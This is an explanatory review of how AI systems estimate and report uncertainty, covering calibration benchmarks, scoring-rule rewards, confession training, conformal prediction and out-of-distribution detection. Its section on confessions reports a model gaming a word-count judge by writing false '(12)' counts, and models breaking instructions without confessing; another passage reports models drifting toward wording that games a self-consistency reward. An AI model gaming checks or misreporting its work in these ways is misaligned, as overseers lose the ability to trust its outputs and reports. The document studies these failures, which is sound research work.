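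High semantic entropy can mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that the question is ambiguous. Ten answers to "Who won the race?" might name six winners for either reason. The method was designed to remove variation in wording, and it doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

### How well recent models judge themselves

The Brier score is a common measure of how well stated confidence matches results. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random on four-choice questions and reports 25% confidence scores, on average, 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875.

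*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions, and five did worse than that honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a Brier score of 0.367, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it partly measures ability, but the most accurate model did not have the lowest score.

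One category consisted of questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. Models tended to report 25% confidence on these, which is right for a pure guess, although the better models guessed correctly more often than that. Models were overconfident mostly on questions that looked answerable, such as puzzles about moving objects or the exact wording of famous books.

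Language models look less well calibrated on harder tasks. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 for 100 unproved conjectures from geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, with a probability for each one. They removed problems that were badly formulated or that others had already solved, which left 87. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled nine. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

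Some of that gap comes from the design, because a model that picks the problems it rates most highly will pick many it has overrated. The ranking was still useful, since the model settled four of the 17 problems it gave at least 75%, but only five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the scores to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict which attempts would work.

In other tasks even the ranking fails. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing an author's age from a passage. Their stated confidence was unrelated to correctness in some cases, and Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok reported higher confidence when they were wrong. A company that sent only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have had the reviewer check the wrong ones. The case study is narrow, but it is relevant here because the models relied on a misleading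 cue, the style of the writing, and the tank classifier also relied on a misleading cue.

Anthropic found a similar problem in Claude Opus 5. The system card, which reports the model's safety tests, describes "a surprising number of cases" where the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If the model was unsure, its doubt could have been detected even though its answer did not express it.

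### How grading teaches a model to guess

According to Kalai and colleagues, models leave out their doubts because developers train and compare them on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose the model's best guess has a probability p of being right:

- "I don't know" scores 0.
- Guessing scores p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average.

If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing earns a higher score on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Grading of this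 kind also gives no credit for asking what the user meant, so it discourages models from seeking clarification as well as from admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating the confidence threshold t in the instructions. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Their paper lists the penalty as 2, but their formula gives 3.) A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − 3(1 − p) on average, or 4p − 3, which is above zero only if p is above 0.75. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. An evaluator can vary t and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

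How a developer counts errors can change which model looks better. In another system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net accuracy is slightly lower. A test that counted only right answers would rank it above Mythos 5.

The expected-score argument shows that the incentive exists, but measuring the damage takes experiments. The GPT-4 chart shows worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues measured stated confidence in Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and found it nearly useless from the start. It ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time before reinforcement learning and 50%, the rate expected by chance, after training with a right-or-wrong reward. The pretrained model may have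 been calibrated in the probabilities it gave to answers, as GPT-4 was before reinforcement learning, but unable to put that into words. Such a model would still have to learn to express its doubts, even if later training did no damage.

### Rewards that make honesty pay

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities that gives the best average result to someone who states the true probability. The Brier score is one. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average penalty is

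p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the model can't change it by misreporting. The other term is zero only when q equals p. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50%, and 0.30 if it states 100%.

A model trained on the Brier score alone would have a way to cheat. It could give an answer that it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence and pay no penalty at all, which beats 0.21. Damani and colleagues close this loophole in their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), by adding one point for a right answer:

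reward = 1 if right, 0 if wrong, minus the Brier penalty

The average reward then works out to p² − (q − p)², which is highest when the model's stated probability, q, equals the true probability, p. The reward is then p², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, reported honestly, earns 0.49 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer still earns zero. Not every proper scoring rule would work. If the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, and the deliberately wrong answer would again earn more.

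Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on these questions and on six other sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten bands of confidence.

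| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model trained to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

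RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without that analysis.

The last column matters more for a system that meets unfamiliar cases. The error there was 0.21, less than half that of ordinary training, but still large enough that answers given 80% confidence could easily be right only 60% of the time. When the model gave several contradictory answers to one of these unfamiliar questions, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. A scoring rule makes reporting honest confidence the best strategy on the training questions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will do the same on other questions.

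RLCR needs the correct answer to every training question. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to train models without these answers. In each round, the model invents 50–60 tasks that it considers either feasible or infeasible for itself. It then judges each task's feasibility eight times, and the reward is the share of judgments that match the majority, so a 6–2 split earns 0.75. After up to 30 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B classified its own tasks consistently 43.1% of the time, up from 33.6%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.1% to 63.1% on SelfAware, an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 62.2% to 68.3%.

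This reward does not depend on whether the verdicts are correct, so a model that called every task feasible all eight times would earn the maximum. Kale and Dhami saw models drift toward wording that secured agreement, and they added filters to remove such tasks. They also list a temperature of zero for the verdicts. At that setting a model always picks its most probable next word, so the eight verdicts should be nearly identical, and it is unclear what the reward was measuring. The SelfAware result suggests that something improved, but Kale and Dhami compared the trained models only with their untrained versions, so another kind of training might have worked as well.

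Their examples also show that such a signal can easily mix a limit on the model's ability with a guess about what its supervisor allows. Qwen labeled as infeasible a task to extract social security numbers and credit card details from customers' emails. A model can certainly write code to do that, so the task is infeasible only in the sense that the model's developers wouldn't want it done.

### Admitting failure in a separate report

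Developers often reward only the final result, so nothing in the training determines whether a model admits its failures. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times on a number puzzle, starting each time from a version that already reported its failures and rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. The trained models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters only the rounding, could move the share of failures admitted from 19% to 85%.

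This is the tank problem with behaviors in place of photographs. Admitting failure and keeping quiet earn the same reward, so which one a model learns is down to chance. Feng and colleagues tested this explanation using the phrase "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether to use it, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across training runs. When they tied it to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models were still following the rule perfectly at the end of training. They also made the admissions more consistent by penalizing the model for departing from its starting behavior on failed puzzles, but this made the small models worse at the task.

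A developer can instead reward the report directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, a "confession", after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. If, as it appears, that is a share of all cases, the share of violations that went unreported was higher.

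Because a reward model can be fooled, a model might learn to lie in its confessions too. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, OpenAI researchers Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that it wouldn't, because the truth is usually easier to defend. If a false confession convinces the judge half the time and an honest one convinces it more often, honesty earns more reward. They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. On tasks with strict sentence lengths, the model learned to cheat by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge accepted it. When the same judge scored its confessions, the model learned to admit the trick nearly every time.

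A false word count is easy to point out, but if a model reports that everything went well, checking the report can take as much work as checking the answer. In a small reproduction using a model of about eight billion parameters, the blogger abhishuoza found that honest confessions depended heavily on whether the model could verify its own work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) addresses a separate concern, that training a model to confess might change how it answers, by putting the honest reporter in a LoRA adapter that is switched off while the main model works.

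The confession's list of ambiguities is the part most relevant here, because the model can use it to say that its instructions were unclear, and the reward model checks how complete the list is. But OpenAI found that almost all the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. A model that notices only one reading of an instruction has no ambiguity to list. It is in the same position as the learner that has only brightness rules. Barak and colleagues concede that a model might answer the form's questions honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The model also confesses after the work is done, which is too late if the mistake can't be undone.

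### Doubt about what the user wants

Nearly all these experiments measure doubt about facts or about the model's own ability. Kalai and colleagues explicitly exclude doubt about what the user meant. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones. Their definition of an error can't account for this misunderstanding because nothing in the prompt shows which kind of phone the user meant. RLCR's confidence score is a single number for the chance that an answer will be marked right, whatever the source of the doubt.

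For two of the conjectures, Khaitan and colleagues unknowingly used a problem statement that left out a condition, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's solutions relied on the omission. In one case, the model set a quantity to zero, so the equation no longer imposed any real restriction. Both solutions were correct for the problem as written but useless for the one the mathematicians cared about. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of whether the model would find a proof would not have revealed the missing condition.

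A model can reduce this kind of doubt by asking clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues describe a progression from systems that abstain when uncertain, to systems that identify whether the cause is missing knowledge, limited ability or an ambiguous request, to systems that choose clarifying questions based on how much information they expect to gain. This last step resembles the guessing game with a hidden cutoff, except that the unknown is what the person means. If a request has four equally likely meanings, a question that splits them evenly provides one bit of information, compared with an average of about 0.81 bits for a question that separates one meaning from the other three.

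The best-known experiment with real users is *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), by Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues. A language model interviewed people about their preferences in three areas: which articles they would like to read, what should count as a valid email address, and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. It asked open questions or invented borderline cases for the person to judge. The researchers then tested how well a model could predict the person's decisions on new cases. The interviews were often more informative than instructions the users wrote themselves or examples they labeled. Users also reported that the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This last result matters because a learner that uses a version space can only ask about distinctions already in its hypothesis class. A language model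 can draw on what people have written about bread and theft, so it may well raise a consideration that neither the programmer nor the user would have listed.

*STaR-GATE* (2024), by Chinmaya Andukuri and colleagues, trained a model to ask better questions. The model questioned a simulated user with a hidden personality, and training reinforced questions that made a good personalized answer more likely. After two rounds of training, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. This figure probably overstates how well the method would work with real users, who are less patient than simulated ones and don't have a written description of what they want.

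In both experiments, the researchers had already decided that the model should ask questions. The results are good evidence that a language model's questions can uncover what a person wants, but the experiments didn't test whether a model would recognize an unclear request by itself or answer a clear one without asking questions.

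## Measuring how well the data cover a case

Ensembles, hidden states and stated confidence all reflect what a model has learned, so a model that relies on brightness can misjudge the cloudy tank with no sign of uncertainty. A fourth group of researchers prefers to measure, from outside the model, how the training data relate to the case. If the data contain too few similar cases, the system should ask, even when the model is confident.

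### Counting the labels in each direction

The Bayesian linear head, which did best in most of *RewardUQ*'s comparisons, works this way. It takes the embedding z of a prompt and answer, computes the reward as a weighted sum of its entries, and computes the uncertainty as

u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + the sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over all training pairs

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers in a pair, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the strength of the prior, the head's starting assumption that its weights are near zero. H works as a tally of the labels the head has received along each direction, and u is large where there are few labels.

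Suppose an embedding has two entries, one for length and one for accuracy, and λ is 1. In each of ten training pairs, the two answers differ only in length, by (1, 0). H then has 11 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so u is 1/√11, or about 0.30, in the length direction and still 1.00 in the accuracy direction.

| Labels so far | u for (1, 0) | u for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
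| Ten along (1, 0) | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Eleven along (1, 0) | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Ten along (1, 0), one along (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.71 |

An eleventh label about length would be almost worthless, while the first label about accuracy lowers the uncertainty there from 1.00 to 0.71. The raters' choices don't appear in the formula. If they had split five to five on the ten pairs, u would still be 0.30, so the head doesn't keep asking about a question on which people disagree. (The exact formula gives less weight to pairs with a clear favorite. *RewardUQ* leaves the weights out, because with them the head would have to recompute the whole sum after every update.)

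This is a graded version of the KWIK learner's test in the network of paths. That learner could work out the cost of [0, 1, 1] from two edges it had crossed, but not the cost of [0, 0, 1]. With λ at 0.01 and those two crossed edges as the data, the formula gives an uncertainty of about 1.4 for [0, 1, 1] and 7.1 for [0, 0, 1].

The weakness is that two cases with the same embedding always get the same u. If an embedding records trees and brightness but not tanks, a tank under clouds gets the same embedding as empty woods under clouds. After 10,000 labels on cloudy woods, u would be about 0.01 for both, and the head would be almost certain about a tank that was not in its training data. Taylor and colleagues made the same point about Bayesian classifiers. A classifier with a variable for how much light levels matter would automatically become unsure about photos whose classification depends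 on it, but they considered it "quite difficult in practice" to have the right variables. That may be why the choice of starting model affected this head so much.

### Distance and density tests

Other tests ask only whether an input is unusual. The best known uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the center of a class, relative to how widely the training cases spread in that direction. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies it to a guardrail that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe:

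d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

Here f(x) is the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, μ is the average of that list over the training cases in one class, and Σ describes how those lists spread around μ. If the spread (standard deviation) is 3 along one feature and 1 along another, a prompt 3 units from μ has a distance of 1 if it lies along the first feature and 3 if it lies along the second. The guardrail flags a prompt if its distance from the nearer class center μ exceeds a cutoff.

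Some measures of coverage assume that the network gathers each class around a center, as *ReMaD* (2026) points out. A nearest-neighbor test avoids this assumption by measuring the distance to the most similar training cases, but it must compare every new input with stored examples, which is slow for large datasets.

These tests work moderately well when the new cases are plainly different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) trained a network on handwritten digits from 0 to 5 and tested whether its distance measure could pick out digits from 6 to 9. An unfamiliar digit scored as more unusual than a familiar one 89% of the time. If the paper's error rate is defined in the usual way, a cutoff that accepted 95% of the familiar digits also accepted 44% of the unfamiliar ones. In one case the network classified an 8 as a 3, although the 8 lay closer to the training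 2s than to the 3s. Seeing those neighbors can help a person judge whether the input belongs to a new class or is an unusual member of an old one.

A density test trains a separate model to estimate how probable each input is and flags the improbable ones. This can fail badly. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that several kinds of density model trained on photos of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photos like those they were trained on. One reason this can happen is that the most probable input need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable run of 1,000 tosses is all heads, so a density test would rate that run as the most normal, even though real runs have about 600 heads.

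Even a perfect novelty test would flag some cases needlessly, such as the tank on the beach. Researchers have also proved that no test can detect every kind of novelty.

### When training moves a model away from its data

Preference training adds a problem that tests of the input can't catch. The prompts may stay the same while the language model changes what it writes, until it mostly produces answers unlike those that raters compared. Theorists call the language model a policy, π, and measure the change with a ratio. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define global coverage as a limit C on

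π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

for every prompt x, every answer y and every policy that training might produce. The reference model, π_ref, is the one that wrote the answers in the preference data.

Suppose one answer makes up 0.1% of the data but half of what the trained model writes, a ratio of 500. Suppose also that the learned reward is wrong by 1 for this answer and exact for every other. Its average squared error is 0.001 on the data, which looks excellent, but 0.5 on the trained model's own answers, which is larger by the same factor of 500.

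Song and colleagues proved that under global coverage the trained model falls short of the best one by at most about C√ε, where ε is the average squared error on the data. If ε is 0.001, this bound is about 0.06 when C is 2 and about 16 when C is 500. The larger bound guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Without global coverage, offline methods lose even that. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward, where β sets how strongly the method keeps π close to the reference model π_ref. Song and colleagues' counterexample has three answers, and the numbers here are added for illustration. The reference model writes each of the first two answers half the time and never writes the third. The first two both have a true reward of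 0, but training leaves their implied rewards 0.1 too low.

If β is 1, the trained model gives each of the first two answers a probability of about 45%, and the remaining 10% goes to the third answer, which no rater has seen. If β is 0.1, the first two get about 18% each and the third gets 63%. The comparisons wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the model still correctly predicts that raters will split evenly between the first two.

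Online methods, which sample from the language model as it trains, can measure this drift and penalize it directly. Song and colleagues showed that these methods need a limit on the ratio only for policies fairly close to the reference model, provided the learned rewards are bounded. They caution that the ratio can still be exponentially large within that range. They also added an online penalty to DPO and tested it on summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The model's drift, measured by KL divergence, fell from 69 to 49, and its win rate in comparisons rose from 44% to 50%.

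Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, measure coverage in features rather than whole answers, which brings the idea close to the Bayesian head. The data cover a policy well if they vary enough in every direction in which the policy's own answers vary. This coefficient is never larger than the biggest ratio and can be much smaller. They prove that any learner restricted to the original answers may need about C/ε² comparisons to reduce its error to ε, where C is the coverage coefficient. A learner that collects new comparisons on its latest answers needs about C·ln(1/ε). For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, the first learner may need 10,000C comparisons and the second roughly 5C. The advantage depends on a supervisor who can label a new batch after each round, and the proof assumes realizability.

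A model that starts training with good coverage can also lose it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage as the average number of tries a model needs to produce a best answer. Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1, one time in six, a decent answer worth 0.9 half the time, and a worthless one otherwise. If training makes it give the best answer 1% of the time, the decent one 98% and the worthless one 1%, its average reward rises from 0.62 to 0.89, but it now needs an average of 100 tries instead of six. The paper proves that a basic reinforcement learning method can make coverage exponentially worse while the reward improves at every step, even with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Repeatedly updating the reference for that penalty to the most recent model prevents the collapse in the cases the paper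 analyzes. In pretraining, *The Coverage Principle* (2025) found that a model's predictions can keep improving while its coverage of rare, high-quality answers gets worse.

A developer could use the ratio as a warning for a single answer, since both models assign the answer a probability. But if each of an answer's 500 words becomes 1% more probable, the ratio for the whole answer is about 145, so it is hard to say what counts as a large ratio. The ratio is also calculated for each answer separately, so it does not show whether raters have compared two kinds of answer. Short accurate answers and long wrong ones could both be common in the data even if no rater had ever compared one with the other.

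### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't try to measure distance or density. It checks how wrong the model was on a set of cases with known answers and uses the result to decide how many answers to keep in play. With 99 such calibration cases and a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. For each calibration case, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
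2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. The general rule is to take number (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where N is the number of cases and ε the permitted failure rate.
3. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.
4. If exactly one answer remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask the supervisor.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives three answers probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, the set contains only the first, and the system acts. If the probabilities are 55%, 35% and 10%, the set contains the first two, and the system asks.

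The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right answer. The argument does not require realizability or a good model, but a bad model leads to a high threshold, large sets and many queries.

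The 90% rate is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases. With 99 calibration cases, the true rate for a particular calibration set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, so a developer who needs to be sure of reaching 90% has to aim higher or collect more cases.

### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, turned this into KnowNo, a rule for when a robot should ask for help. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model writes four possible actions, the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. If the conformal set includes actions for both bowls, the robot asks which one the person meant.

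Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios and tightened the threshold so that the target would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. In the kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. With a simpler rule, which added options until their probabilities reached a fixed total, the robot had to ask for help in 81% of trials to do equally well. Without help, the robot was right 62% of the time.

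The robot completed only 76% of the tasks because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot perceives the scene correctly and can carry out the plan. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the last two options, the plans still met the target, but the system asked for help 86% of the time.

The counting argument fails for tasks with several steps, because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues solved this by treating a whole task as one case and scoring it by the lowest probability the model gave the correct action at any step. On a food-sorting task with a target of 75%, the robot chose correctly at every step in 76% of trials, but it relied heavily on a person, asking for help at least once in 92% of trials.

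### Deciding when a language model should abstain

A language model that answers questions usually has to give one answer or none, so later methods control the error rate among the answers it gives. (Some instead remove doubtful claims from an answer, as *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes.) Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, start with any uncertainty score, such as semantic entropy, and a set of questions with known answers. For each possible cutoff, they count the n answers the model would give and the number that are wrong. The error rate on these could be low by luck, so they calculate an upper bound:

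share wrong + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Suppose the target error rate is 10% and δ is 0.05. With 500 answers, 25 of them wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is about 10.5%, which is too high. With 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, it is about 8.9%, which is low enough. The method chooses the cutoff that lets the model answer the most questions while keeping the bound within the target, or reports that no cutoff meets the target. If it considers K cutoffs, it computes each bound with δ/K instead of δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, any cutoff it returns is then guaranteed to keep the true error rate within the target.

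Any such method has a limit. Kotte (2026) shows in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that a model with error rate μ must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions to meet a target error rate of α. A model that is wrong 24% of the time must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to meet a 10% target, even if it withholds only wrong ones. The last column of the table applies this formula to some of Dong and Shinnou's results for a 10% target, using a tighter bound than the one above.

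| Model and test | Wrong if it answers everything | Wrong among answers given | Withheld | Least it could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, trivia | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trivia | 16.3% | 8.6% | 48% | 7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, common sense | 27.1% | 9.0% | 39% | 19% |
| Vicuna-13B, common sense | 34.7% | 7.1% | 87% | 27% |

All four met the target, but three withheld far more answers than the minimum, mainly because semantic entropy is an imperfect guide to which answers are wrong. A guarantee makes a weak signal safe to use on familiar questions without improving the signal itself.

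The experiments also departed from the proof, which uses a list of cutoffs fixed in advance. They tried every score in the data and didn't divide δ. In two cases with a 5% target, the average error rates were 5.5% and 5.7%. These averages cover only the random splits of the data where the method found a usable cutoff, which were 14 of 100 in the first case and one of 100 in the second. Even a valid guarantee would allow this, because it limits how often the method returns a bad cutoff across all splits. If the method rarely returns a cutoff, most of the cutoffs it returns can be bad.

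### What an average leaves out

Taylor and colleagues raised two objections to conformal prediction in 2016. One was that being right 95% of the time isn't enough when a single error could be disastrous. The other was that the average can hide where the errors are. A 90% success rate could mean 99% on nine tenths of the cases and 9% on the rest, which may be exactly the cases that the training data left open.

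Developers can respond by calibrating each group of cases separately, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does. This helps if they can identify the groups in advance and collect enough examples of each. A conformal set with a 99.9% target needs at least 999 calibration cases per group before it can exclude anything, and that many are hard to collect for a rare hazard.

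The other objection was that the cases have to be exchangeable, which Taylor and colleagues considered only slightly weaker than requiring independent samples from a fixed distribution. The tank network shows how the method can fail when they aren't. Suppose all 99 calibration photos come from the original two days and one has the wrong label. The network that relies on brightness gives the recorded label a 99% probability on the other 98, so the threshold is 0.01. It also gives "no tank" a 99% probability for the cloudy tank. The conformal set therefore contains only that wrong answer, so the system doesn't ask about it.

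Kotte tested this kind of failure with language models by calibrating a cutoff on one dataset and using it on another. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. The models were wrong 40–84% of the time on the new datasets, so they would have had to withhold between a third and four fifths of their answers to meet the target. The assumption is still standard in new work, including *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026).

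Statisticians have found several ways to weaken it, such as giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed that the guarantee still holds when the inputs change if each calibration case is weighted by how much more common its kind has become, as long as the right answers for given inputs stay the same. This weight is the coverage ratio again, and it has the same weakness. If no calibration photo shows a tank under clouds, there is no such photo to weight more heavily. A later method by Dennis Ulmer and colleagues, which *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes, calibrates each prediction on its nearest stored neighbors, so it also needs relevant neighbors.

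Another approach, introduced by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès in 2021, adjusts the threshold during use, making the model more cautious after errors and less cautious after successes. This controls the error rate over a long run, but it can adjust only after errors have been observed, so it is no use where the first one is fatal. Kotte found that it reduced violations from 60% to 4% of settings when the data changed gradually, but failed on the same number of dataset transfers as a fixed cutoff. Both figures are hard to interpret because the update rule that Kotte prints is backwards. It lowers the confidence required for an answer when there are too many errors, which would make the model answer more.

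Kotte's last remedy is a monitor that is given the correct answer for every case, including those on which the model abstains, and releases an answer only when the accumulated evidence supports it. It never exceeded the target on the 16 transfers. Kotte also proved that, if the data can change in any way, no method that receives results only for the answers it releases can give this guarantee. The supervisor therefore has to check the withheld cases too, so the system no longer saves the supervisor much work.

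## Why some doubt that any such signal can be trusted

Skeptics think the weaknesses of all these methods have a common cause. A system computes a warning signal from limited information, just as it computes its answers, so the signal can be wrong for the same reasons. Four arguments support this view, and each has a serious reply.

### Learning what is unfamiliar from familiar examples

A judgment that the data are too thin is itself an inference from those data. A detector of unfamiliar inputs trains only on familiar ones, yet must tell the two apart. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is possible. It requires the detector's error to approach the lowest achievable as the training data grow, whatever share of new cases is unfamiliar. It proves that no method can meet this requirement for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar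 distributions.

An extreme case shows why. Suppose the unfamiliar photos look exactly like the familiar ones. If 1% of new photos are unfamiliar, the best detector accepts everything and is wrong 1% of the time. If 99% are unfamiliar, the best detector flags everything and is again wrong 1% of the time. The training set is the same in both situations, so the learner has to use the same detector. If it flags a share q of the photos, its error rates in the two situations are

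0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) and 0.01q + 0.99(1 − q)

These always add up to 1, so the detector is wrong at least half the time in one of the situations.

Nobody could tell identical photos apart, but Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. In that case, they found, standard neural networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photos meet this condition, but even a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels allows 2^10,000 pictures. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the paper, shows that if there is only one familiar class, the learner must also be able to represent almost every way of dividing the inputs into familiar and unfamiliar.

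*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result but also shows that an extra assumption avoids it. The paper studies a cautious procedure that accepts an input only if no unfamiliar distribution compatible with the data could have produced it. Given only that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, the procedure can accept only the exact inputs in its training set. Given also that unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a distance τ from familiar ones, it can accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. With enough data, it then accepts nearly all familiar inputs and never accepts an unfamiliar one.

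So detection can work, but only under an assumption that the training data can't confirm. The assumption is reasonable for pictures with clearly different subjects and styles, but it fails for the cloudy tank if the learner measures distance in pixels.

Some of the missing information is often free, however, because the new cases themselves are available before anyone has labeled them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use a batch of unlabeled new cases to decide where to abstain:

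1. Train a classifier on the labeled cases.
2. Look for another rule in the hypothesis class that agrees with the classifier on the training cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rule remains.

A brightness classifier would label every training photo the same way as the rule "tank if a tank is present." If the new batch contained many tanks under clouds, the two rules would label those photos differently, and the system would abstain on them.

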